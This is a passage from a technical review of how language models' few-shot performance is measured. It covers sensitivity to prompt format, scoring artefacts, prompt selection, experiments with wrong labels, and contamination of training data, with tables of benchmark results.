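| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some individual tasks.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (not the Xie and Liang of the Bayesian theory), reports from 132,000 prompt variants that higher average performance goes with lower variance. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, since a model that scores 99% has almost no room to vary. But the large models in this comparison are also less sensitive to the prompt, since Qwen 2.5 7B scored within two points of GPT-4.1 and its spread was six times as large.

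Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two leading commercial models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks without demonstrations. Many of their changes go beyond format, such as typing errors and paraphrases, but one group only adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt. With these additions, accuracy varied on average by 1.6 points for GPT-5, 3.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.4 for Qwen 32B and 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Changes to the words, such as typing errors, affected the commercial models more, lowering accuracy by up to 9.3 points for GPT-5 and 6.5 for Claude, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude more accurate but reduced its average loss from such changes only from 2.8 points to 2.4. Among the six open models, a single change altered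 the ranking in 63% of cases.

Size alone does not explain the improvement. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama-2-70B-chat's scores differed by 45 points between the best and worst prompts and varied slightly more than those of the 7-billion-parameter version. Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't explain it either, because it raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity in place, according to the studies reviewed in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026). Training on deliberately varied prompts seems to help more. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes Nvidia's software for generating training data, reports that the scores of early versions of the company's Nemotron models swung by up to 15 points when the same questions were phrased differently. Nvidia then varied the instructions and answer formats in 75% of the prompts in one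 part of the training mix, and the variation fell by about half.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Some of the sensitivity may come from scoring programs that reject correct answers because of their form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this kind of rigidity accounts for much of the published effect. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared conventional scoring with a language model acting as judge. On ARC-Challenge, the harder of the ARC science questions, the accuracy of Google's open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and 12 templates. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

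The models' rankings also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured how closely the rankings agreed from one template to another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92. People who checked a sample of answers largely agreed with the judge.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) varied the instructions about how to present the answer, using 140,000 answers from four instruction-tuned models. Differences in accuracy closely followed differences in how often a program could read the answer. A programmer who needs output in a fixed form might still count an unreadable answer as a real failure, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model can do the task should not count it as one.

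But rigid marking can't be the whole explanation. Sclar and colleagues ranked the permitted answers by probability for their main results, so a model could not lose marks by phrasing its answer unexpectedly, and the spreads were still large. In Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice comparison, the conventional method also ranked the options by probability, while the judge read answers that the models had written. The experiment therefore changed how answers were obtained, instead of marking the same answers more generously. It shows that Gemma-2 could write the right answer under every template, and that under some templates the probabilities of the options were a bad guide to this ability.

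In contrast, Seleznyov and colleagues found that requiring an exact match to the model's written answer was less stable than ranking the options by probability. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation over formats averaged about 16 points with exact matching and about 1.5 with ranking. Neither method is therefore stable in general. The probabilities may have been more reliable than in Hua and colleagues' experiment because the prompts included two demonstrations, in the same format as the question, that showed the expected form of answer.

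A model's average score can also stay steady while its answers to individual questions change with the template. Human markers in Hua and colleagues' study checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Answers were consistently right or consistently wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On questions a model can't answer reliably, the template may change whether it gets them right, and the changes largely cancel out in the total. The judge also improved ranking agreement less on GPQA, where it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50 for the four open models. Romanou and colleagues estimate that more than a quarter of the variation in whether commercial models answered correctly came from changes to the prompt rather than from question difficulty. They ran each version once, so some of that share may be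 random variation in the models' output.

The artefact argument thus explains many of the most dramatic figures from instruction-tuned models. This is good news for anyone who uses such a model in conversation, but it also gives reason to doubt some few-shot scores. If demonstrations raise a score mainly by showing the expected form of answer, as they may have done for GPT-3 on WebQuestions, a more lenient judge would accept many of the answers given without demonstrations, and much of the apparent few-shot gain would disappear.

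### Formats that hide ability

A poor format can make a model look incapable of something it can do. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, gave 22 open models the same multiple-choice questions without demonstrations, once with lettered options and once in the cloze format, which scores the text of each answer. These are the average scores on four of their eight benchmarks:

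| Benchmark | Task | Letters (%) | Cloze (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Answer a science question | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | Answer a question on an academic or professional subject | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a passage | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | Choose a sensible way to do something practical | 60.3 | 78.0 |

In the cloze format, these models choose the correct HellaSwag ending about 70% of the time. A researcher who tested them only with answer letters would compare their scores with the 25% expected from guessing, and might wrongly conclude that they have little idea how an everyday scene continues. On ARC-Challenge, a researcher who used only the cloze format could underestimate the models instead. Lee and colleagues suggest that continuing a passage resembles what models do in training, while many exam questions make sense only if the options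 appear together.

Demonstrations helped much more in the unsuitable format than in the suitable one. This makes the gain over a zero-shot score harder to use as a measure of few-shot ability, because the gain will be larger if the zero-shot format was bad. Even with ten demonstrations in the unsuitable format, the models often scored lower than they had with none in the suitable format. Janus's sorting test with GPT-3 had the same outcome.

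Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 had a few-shot score of 49.4%, no better than guessing, on the word-in-context task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A redesigned prompt reportedly closed about half of the gap. If so, the original prompt was partly responsible for the low score, and critics who took the score as a limit of the model judged too quickly.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small program to choose the better format for each question. The average score rose by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA compared with using the better single format throughout. These gains may be inflated, because the paper lists the index of the answer among the program's inputs. If that means the correct answer, the program could learn to pick whichever format favours it. A result on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, suggests this may have happened.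 The method raised Qwen3 0.6B from about 53%, close to guessing, to 81%, while the much larger Qwen3 8B reached only 71% with the same method. If two formats produce unrelated guesses on a two-option question, at least one of them is right about 75% of the time, so a program given the correct answer could produce a high score from a model that was mostly guessing. The simple comparison of letters with cloze doesn't have this problem.

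Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made larger changes in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions, with three wordings of each. A model solved a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B, an open model, solved 76.7% of the test questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. The first figure overstates the model's ability, because a model that guessed would solve about half of the true-or-false versions. Fill-in-the-blank questions are much harder to guess. GLM4-9B solved 24.8% of them, but it failed about half of that 24.8% in at least one other format.

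Rigid matching is an unlikely cause, since three language models judged the written answers. Faulty rewriting may explain some of the failures, because human checkers judged that only about 92% of sampled rewrites kept the same answer. Still, the result makes it hard to say simply that this model does or doesn't know an answer. Further training on multiple-choice questions alone raised its multiple-choice score from 47.7% to 53.2% but left the share of questions it solved in all four formats at 12.1%. Training on all four formats raised that share to 19.6%. A larger model in the same family, GLM4-32B, solved 26.0% in all four formats before any such training.

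### Choosing the best prompt

If poor formats can hide ability, it seems reasonable to try several and report the best. The trouble is that the best of several scores is higher than a typical one even if nobody has learned anything about the model. Suppose that a model's accuracy averages 60% over all reasonable formats, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). The largest of ten random draws from such a distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

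60 + 1.54 × 5 = 67.7

| Formats tried | Expected best score (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 |
| 5 | 65.8 |
| 10 | 67.7 |
| 20 | 69.3 |
| 100 | 72.5 |

A standard deviation of 5 points across prompt formats is realistic for a small model. Based on measurements by Seleznyov and colleagues, picking the best of ten formats would add about 8 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.5 for GPT-4.1. Two equally good models could therefore seem to differ by several points because one team tried more prompts. The same can happen within one model. With a standard deviation of 5 points, if a team tries ten formats for its few-shot prompt and only one for its zero-shot prompt, useless demonstrations will appear to add 7.7 points.

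How well the winning format does on new questions depends on why the scores varied. If each format were tested on its own random sample of 1,000 questions, luck with the questions would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Most of the observed 5 points would then reflect real differences between formats, and the winner should score about 67.0% on new questions. With samples of 100 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and the winner should score only about 60.3% on new questions. A separate test set corrects for the inflation caused by luck, but not for the inflation caused by using labelled answers to find a format that really is better than most.

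*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) argued that this use of labelled answers disqualifies many results as few-shot learning. Perez and colleagues call it tuned few-shot learning when researchers use a large set of extra labelled examples to choose the prompt, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3. In true few-shot learning, the demonstrations are the only labelled examples available for any purpose, including choosing the prompt. Anyone with hundreds of extra examples could train on them, so Perez and colleagues say that tuned few-shot methods should be compared with ordinary training on the same total amount of data.

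They then measured how much the extra examples helped. They tested nine models, including four sizes of GPT-3, on completing facts such as a person's place of birth. There were 41 types of fact, each with five demonstrations and an average of 12 candidate prompts. To choose a prompt by cross-validation, they hid one of the five demonstrations, measured the probability the model gave to that demonstration's answer when shown the other four, and repeated this for each demonstration. They also tried a related method in which the model predicts each demonstration from the ones before it.

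Both methods chose prompts that scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, which researchers could identify only with extra labelled examples. The methods closed 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best, so the best prompts must have been roughly 6 to 12 points above average, similar to the gain in the worked example. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice, because five examples are too few to tell a dozen prompts apart reliably.

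Whether prompt selection is legitimate depends on the claim. Researchers who want to show that a model has an ability can search for prompts as widely as they like, provided that the final score comes from questions not used in the search. If they want to show that the model can learn a task from five examples, they have to count every labelled example that influenced the prompt. GPT-3's tuned scores are decent evidence that it has an ability, but weaker evidence that it can learn a task from a few examples.

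### Reporting more than one format

Sclar and colleagues recommend publishing a range of scores over plausible formats. Their software keeps this affordable by testing many formats on small batches of questions and using most of the evaluations on those that may be the best or worst. For GPT-3.5, the search cost less than ten dollars per task on average. A range reveals fragility, but it grows with the number of formats tried. Under the worked example's assumptions, the expected gap between the best and worst formats is about 15 points for ten formats and 25 for a hundred. A range is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also say how many formats they tried. The standard deviation doesn't grow with the number of formats and is easier to compare between papers.

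Averaging the scores from several formats gives a better estimate of typical performance. If the standard deviation across formats is 5 points, the average of ten random formats has a standard error (its typical distance from the true mean) of about 1.6 points. This average is probably the best single figure for comparing models, but it takes ten times as much computation as testing one format, and it will still underestimate what a model can do if the formats are badly chosen.

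Evaluators can also combine a model's outputs across formats instead of averaging its scores. Voronov and colleagues proposed running each question through several templates and averaging the model's probabilities before choosing an answer. In Seleznyov and colleagues' tests, this significantly reduced the spread in scores across formats for half of the eight small models but lowered accuracy, because one very bad format could distort the average. A majority vote worked better for the large models. It cut the spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. The resulting score comes from running the model several times per question, so it may not match what a user gets from asking once.

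Another remedy, batch calibration, corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. If the model gives "positive" a high probability on almost every review, the program subtracts that average preference before choosing. This improved accuracy for all eight small models and reduced the spread significantly for six of them. But the method assumes that the answers are fairly evenly balanced, and its performance dropped the most of the methods tested when 90% of the correct answers were the same. It also uses information from a whole batch of test questions, which a person with a few examples and one new question wouldn't have.

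Fixing the format in advance takes much less work than testing many formats. It prevents a team from choosing whichever prompt makes its own model look best, and it lets others repeat the test exactly. But it can't make the comparison neutral, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between different models' scores across formats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, therefore treats a fixed format as one more choice that needs testing. At a minimum, it asks researchers to publish the exact template, the text generation settings, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants and the way they combined the results. This would be a considerable improvement, since *POSIX* (2024) reported that the documents announcing widely used models often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity.

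The most useful design for measuring few-shot ability is to draw a set of formats at random before the experiment and test each one with and without demonstrations. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across formats in each condition, the difference between one random few-shot format and one random zero-shot format has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a seven-point gain could easily come from the choice of formats. With ten formats in each condition, the standard error of the average gain is about 2.2 points, or less if the same formats tend to do well in both. A seven-point gain would then be strong evidence that the demonstrations helped, though they might have helped only by clarifying the task or the form of the answer.

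## Experiments that change the examples in the prompt

To find out how demonstrations help, researchers keep the test questions fixed and change the demonstrations. They vary how many there are, put wrong answers in them, or replace them with a clearer request. Wrong answers are especially informative because a model that scores just as well with scrambled answers can't have been learning the task from how the demonstrations pair questions with answers.

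### More examples, or a better request

Demonstrations helped GPT-3 much more on some tests than on others. CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, is scored by word overlap, and the other tests by accuracy.

| Test | No demonstrations | One | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| CoQA | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| StoryCloze (choose a story's ending) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 |
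| HellaSwag (choose a continuation) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| LAMBADA (give a passage's last word) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Demonstrations doubled the score on Natural Questions but made almost no difference on HellaSwag, where the task is already to continue a passage. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format with one demonstration scored lower than the older zero-shot format at every model size. Brown and colleagues suggested that the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern. The smallest model lost almost 20 points even with several examples. Rising scores on this test therefore mostly reflect how well a model picks up the format.

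Brown and colleagues also plotted scores against K, the number of examples in the prompt, for the puzzle in which GPT-3 removes stray symbols from a word. Scores rose more steeply with K for larger models, which they took as a sign that larger models are better at learning from context. But adding a plain description of the task also raised scores, so an instruction can provide some of the same benefit as examples.

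Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tried to make it do all of the work. They had two smaller versions of GPT-3 translate from French to English, first with prompts in the style of the GPT-3 paper and then with a simpler one that put "French:" before the French sentence and "English:" before the gap. A third prompt announced that a masterful French translator "flawlessly translates the phrase". These are the scores of the larger version, Curie, on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation:

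| Prompt | No demonstrations | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's style | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: … English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

With the simple prompt, ten demonstrations added only 0.1 points. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that few-shot examples often serve mainly to locate a task that the model has already learned. This is convincing for translation, but their results don't show that a good request can always replace examples. The GPT-3 paper reported 38.3 for a model of about Curie's size with 64 demonstrations, and none of their prompts reached that. They couldn't run 64 demonstrations because of limits on OpenAI's service, and their rerun of the one-shot test also fell well short of the published score.

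Adding a single example to the simple prompt lowered its score by almost six points. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that the model had treated the example as the start of a story and the new sentence as its next part. Ten examples make it much clearer that the sentences are unrelated.

janus developed these results in a post called *Language models are 0-shot interpreters*, which nost summarises. It is the source of the finding that GPT-3, given no demonstrations, often didn't attempt a translation at all. janus suspected that an unhelpful zero-shot prompt explained most of the few-shot gains in translation, but added that it would take much more testing to be sure.

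*Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) found that corrupting the source sentences in GPT-3's example pairs had surprisingly little effect, while corrupting the translations could reduce quality drastically. If GPT-3 were learning vocabulary from the pairs, both changes should have hurt. The translations seem to have mattered mainly as samples of the kind of text to produce. A method that automatically added this information to a zero-shot prompt made GPT-3's performance competitive with its few-shot performance.

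### What wrong labels can reveal

Classification is a better test of learning than translation because the answer is one of a few labels, and an experimenter can change the labels without changing anything else. Suppose a prompt contains two labelled film reviews, "A warm, funny film" and "Two hours I'll never get back", followed by a third for the model to label, "The plot makes no sense".

| Labels in the prompt | First review | Second review | Answer if the model only recognises the task | Answer if it relies on the pairs |
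|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Random (one possible draw) | positive | positive | negative | positive |
| Flipped | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | a guess | bar |

When the labels are correct, a model that learns the task from the example pairs and one that relies on its training can both score well. Random labels carry no information about which reviews are positive, so accuracy above chance must come from what the model learned in training and from the rest of the prompt. Flipped labels contradict what the model learned in training. With meaningless labels, that training isn't enough, because only the pairs show whether a bad review is a "foo" or a "bar".

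### Random labels and the reply

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, from a version of GPT-2 up to GPT-3, on prompts whose demonstrations had random labels. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They ran each model with both the direct method, which compares the probabilities of the labels given the text, and the channel method, which compares the probabilities of the text given each label.

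Random labels lowered scores by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations with random labels were still much better than none. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations in multiple choice, though it lost nearly ten points in classification. Scores hardly improved with more than eight demonstrations.

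Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the demonstrations. Replacing the input texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by at most 2 with the channel method, which doesn't require the model to produce a label. In the film example, the prompt would therefore help a model by showing that the texts are reviews and that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", even if it assigned those answers at random.

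There are two reasons not to conclude that correct labels are irrelevant. First, random labels are right half the time in a task with two labels. Second, with the direct method, several of the smaller models did little better than guessing on many of the classification sets even when all the labels were correct, so wrong labels could hardly lower their scores. The 2026 survey *Context-Adaptive Inference* still reports that the distribution of the input examples often matters more than the correctness of their labels.

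The reply came within months. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) argued that Min and colleagues' averages hid large differences between tasks. It fitted a straight line to accuracy as the share of correct labels changed:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (share of correct labels)

Over 17 classification datasets, the slope β₁ was as high as 0.309. At that slope, going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower performance by about 31 points, and using random labels in a two-label task would lower it by about 15, much more than the average drop Min and colleagues found. The channel method made models less sensitive to wrong labels, which explains part of the difference. The slope varied between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a set of hate-speech examples, and was usually small where the model was bad at the task.

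The paper also proposed a ratio for the share of the few-shot gain that depends on correct labels:

(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no demonstrations)

If a model scores 80% with correct labels, 70% with random labels and 50% with no demonstrations, the ratio is 10/30. A third of the gain from demonstrations depends on correct labels, and the model keeps the other two thirds when the labels are random.

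On the hate-speech data, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. This gap is weaker evidence of learning from the pairs than it appears, because a model could produce one like it without comparing any text with its label. If most texts in a dataset have the same correct label, reversing the labels fills the prompt with the wrong one. A model that only repeated the most common label in its prompt would then do very well with correct labels and very badly with reversed ones.

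*Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing correct pairs with mismatched pairs, to separate use of the pairing from adaptation to the kinds of output in the prompt. It tested one model for each of six kinds of data on 100 tasks. Accuracy rose with the number of correctly paired examples and stayed much flatter with mismatched ones. Accuracy with mismatched pairs was above zero partly because some tasks, such as always giving the same output, don't depend on the pairing. This is good evidence that models use the mapping from inputs to outputs, and that the benefit grows with more examples.

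### Flipped and meaningless labels

To follow flipped labels, a model has to override what it learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this on five model families, with 16 demonstrations per label. They graded answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual score.

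Flipping the labels had little effect on small models. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer to more than three quarters of the questions. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models fell to about the level of guessing but not clearly below it. The largest of them, the model at the centre of the 2020 dispute, did not pass this test of learning from examples, because the flipped labels disrupted its answers without making it adopt the new rule.

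Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which lowered accuracy only a little in large models but much more in small ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence implies another, the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion weights scored at chance and only the largest did well. Extra demonstrations also helped large models more than small ones. These results are stronger evidence than the GPT-3 paper's curves that larger models learn more from context, because recognising the task isn't enough to choose between "foo" and "bar".

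Instruction tuning raised the accuracy of the smallest PaLM with meaningless labels by 9.6 points. But when the labels were flipped, no tuned PaLM model could get below chance accuracy, as it would have by following the flipped labels. Tuning had made the models better at using new labels but more reliant on the usual meaning of familiar ones. A failure on flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn a mapping, since it may be able to learn the mapping but still label a good review "positive" because that is the word's usual meaning.

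*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) examines the probabilities models assign to answers as well as their accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show when a model becomes less sure of an answer without changing it. The paper finds that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt, although models struggle to fully overcome the preferences they acquired in training. Pan and colleagues combined the two kinds of test, using random labels to measure recognition and meaningless symbols to measure learning.

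### How much is there to learn from "foo" and "bar"?

A model that correctly answers "bar" has used the pairs, but it may have learned very little. It probably already knew the difference between good and bad reviews, and only had to find out that this difference was the relevant one and which word went with which side. Suppose it considers 1,000 familiar ways to divide texts into two groups, such as by sentiment, topic or length. There are two ways to assign the words to each, so it has 2,000 candidate rules. Each labelled example can at best eliminate half of those remaining, so eleven well-chosen examples would be enough, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. Wei and colleagues gave 32 in a two-label task, which is plenty for choosing among known distinctions but far too few to teach a model from nothing what makes a review favourable.

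Label experiments can therefore show whether a model uses the mapping in its prompt, but not whether the mapping was new to it. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that a model trained on a mixture of hidden tasks can pick them up efficiently from a prompt, and described the process as "more about identifying the task than about learning it". This description fits the film-review experiments well. But Wei and colleagues also found that the largest models could do linear classification, which assigns lists of numbers to classes using a weighted sum and a cut-off. A model may know this type of rule from training, but it still has to work out the particular weights, or something equivalent, from the examples. Kossen and colleagues also report that models can learn truly novel tasks in context.

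### Chat models and better templates

Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tested five models on nine datasets in 56 languages, with up to eight demonstrations. Demonstrations helped mostly in tasks where the model had to write an answer. In classification they often made no difference or lowered scores, and where they helped, the improvement levelled off after two to four demonstrations. The averages don't show how much the effect varied between languages. In a test of whether two sentences mean the same, demonstrations raised Llama 2's score by 2.3 points in Japanese and lowered it by 10.3 in English.

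Zhang and colleagues noticed that chat models with no demonstrations tended to add remarks such as "Sure! I can help you with that", which the scoring program couldn't handle. They therefore added instructions about the form of the answer. On XQuAD, which asks for answers taken from a passage, and on a similar test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then did better with no demonstrations than they had done with four under the original instructions. The new instructions also reduced the importance of correct answers in the demonstrations. These are the XQuAD scores, by word overlap, with four demonstrations:

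| Model | Original instructions, correct answers | Original, random answers | New instructions, correct answers | New, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 38.9 | 33.0 | 43.8 | 38.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.2 | 62.7 | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 79.3 | 79.8 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4 did as well with random answers in the examples as with correct ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the benefit of demonstrations may be overestimated and that models are not actually learning these tasks from the prompt. That seems right for GPT-4 on this test, since it could already find an answer in a passage and needed at most instructions on how to write it.

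The results for base models are harder to interpret. Random answers lowered Llama 2's score on XQuAD by almost 27 points, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that demonstrations give base models knowledge about the task. But the random answers came from other questions, so they would usually not appear in the passage. Such demonstrations don't show that the task is to copy something from the passage. The drop could therefore mean that Llama 2 no longer recognised the task, and the same is true when random sentences replace translations. Wrong answers test learning cleanly only when they still look like possible answers to the question.

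### Hundreds of examples

Models later than GPT-3 can take prompts with thousands of demonstrations, called many-shot prompts. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompts of 50 to 8,192 demonstrations beat prompts of 1 to 32 by between 5 and 36 points on tasks that included translation, planning and mathematics. Recognising the general task should take a few examples at most, so these gains are hard to attribute to it, though a longer prompt can also convey finer points such as preferred terms and style. Many-shot results are only indirect evidence of few-shot ability, since anyone with 8,000 solved examples has enough for ordinary fine-tuning.

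The clearest case of learning from a long prompt relies on more than demonstrations. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* discusses MTOB, which tests translation to and from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, and gives the model a grammar book in its prompt. Gemini 1.5 came close to human level. It could hardly have known much Kalamang beforehand, so it must have learned most of what it needed from the prompt, but a grammar book provides far more information than a handful of examples.

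### De Wynter's test of learning

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is among the largest studies of learning from prompts. It made 1.89 million predictions with each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. It starts from a standard definition in learning theory, that a system has learned a task if its error on new cases stays below some limit, even when those cases come from a different distribution than the examples. For example, a person who has learned to tell whether a string contains an even number of zeros can still do it when long runs of zeros become more common.

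The nine tasks were artificial. One was this test for an even number of zeros, known as parity. In others, the model had to decide whether a string contained "abcabb", whether one string was the reverse of another, or whether a list of moves led through a maze. Eight had yes-or-no answers, and the ninth asked for the balance left in a vending machine after a series of purchases. Each prompt contained 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples. Some prompts gave only examples, and others added a description of the task, a scheme for step-by-step reasoning, or instructions that a program had optimised. De Wynter also deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a task would score about 95%.

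For five of the tasks, de Wynter also trained three simple learning programs (a decision tree, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour program) and reported the best result. A nearest-neighbour program gives a new case the label of the most similar training cases.

| Task | Language models, average with the best prompt (%) | Best single language model (%) | Best simple learner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
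| Find a pattern in a string | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Parity | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Check operations on a stack | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Recognise a reversed string | 61 | 77 | 72 |

The averages for the last two tasks leave out models that ran out of tokens. The simple learners beat the average language model on three of the five tasks, but they had 2,000 training examples, while the language models had at most 100 in the prompt. A language model that matches a program with twenty times as many examples is doing well as a few-shot learner, if it learns the rule from the examples. But the best prompts often also described the task in words, and the simple learners never saw these descriptions. The language models' figures are also inflated because they are the best results over several prompts and numbers of examples.

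The best average scores usually came with 50 or 100 examples, which de Wynter takes as evidence against the idea that a few are enough. Some of the improvement came from learning what form the answer should take. On one maze task, the average score for prompts without a description rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. De Wynter counted any answer in the wrong form as an error, and guessing in the right form would have scored about 50%, so a score of 9% means that most answers were in the wrong form. The models could therefore get from 9% to 50% without any knowledge of mazes, but to reach 77% they had to distinguish good paths from bad ones. On the vending-machine sums, more examples made almost no difference, and the average never got above 16%.

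Two further experiments show how much the instructions and the labels contributed. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, scores started very low but approached those of the normal prompts as the number of examples grew, so the examples could largely make up for missing instructions. In another experiment, GPT-4o received only examples with the answer "no", and its average accuracy was at least as high as with the normal mixture of "yes" and "no" examples. Examples of one answer can't show where the boundary between "yes" and "no" lies, so GPT-4o must have relied heavily on the instructions, its prior knowledge or the general look of the inputs.

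Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples. De Wynter fitted a line to the decline, and the slope was −0.4 for prompts with examples alone, −0.5 for optimised instructions and −1.4 for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that models do learn from a prompt, but not robustly, because they pick up regularities in the particular examples they see. The average slopes are all negative but small, and the models differed so much that the slope for step-by-step reasoning has a standard deviation of 1.9. Large differences between similar tasks are stronger evidence for the conclusion. A very simple machine that reads its input once can solve both the pattern task and one of the maze tasks, yet the models' best average was 94% on the pattern task and 63% on the maze task.

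*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2024) also tested models on cases unlike their examples, using tasks that depend on the grammatical structure of sentences. Results varied widely between models, and the training data and type of fine-tuning explained more of the variation than model size did. Models trained on code generalised better. Two models may therefore both score well on new cases that resemble the demonstrations, even though one has learned the rule and the other a shortcut. Most of de Wynter's tasks are textbook problems that a model may have seen in training. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) address this problem in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* by generating languages at random.

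### Models that reason before they answer

De Wynter left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini because an experimenter can't control their built-in reasoning. De Wynter conjectures that these models would score higher but would still be brittle and uneven across tasks. Worked solutions in a prompt may limit how long these models reason. Yandex dropped demonstrations from its hard mathematics and programming tests for this reason.

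That argument against worked solutions doesn't apply to demonstrations that give only a question and its answer. If the task depends on a rule that the instructions don't state, a reasoning model needs such examples as much as any other model does. It could also use its reasoning to propose a rule, check it against each example and try another if the first one fails. The 2026 experiment with fruit words turned reasoning off or down, so it can't show how much this would help. Running the tests with flipped and meaningless labels, with reasoning off and then on, would measure it directly.

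## Studies of what the model met in training

A model that does well after five demonstrations may have read thousands of similar examples in training, so its score does not show that five were enough. Three kinds of earlier exposure can mislead a tester. The training text may contain the test items themselves, with their answers, which researchers call test data contamination. It may contain other solved examples of the same task, such as sentences printed beside their translations, which they call task contamination. Or it may give the model practice in the test's format, such as thousands of questions with lettered options on unrelated subjects. A model that has memorised test items can score well without being able to do the task. Solved examples and practice in the format can give it a real ability, but one that it had before it saw the prompt.

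### GPT-3's own check

Brown and colleagues tried to remove every overlap between GPT-3's training text and their benchmarks before training, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They estimated the effect afterwards instead. They marked a test item as suspect if it shared a run of 13 words with the training text, then scored GPT-3 on the remaining items alone. On a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the items were suspect. In most cases, though, GPT-3 scored almost the same on the remaining items as on the full set.

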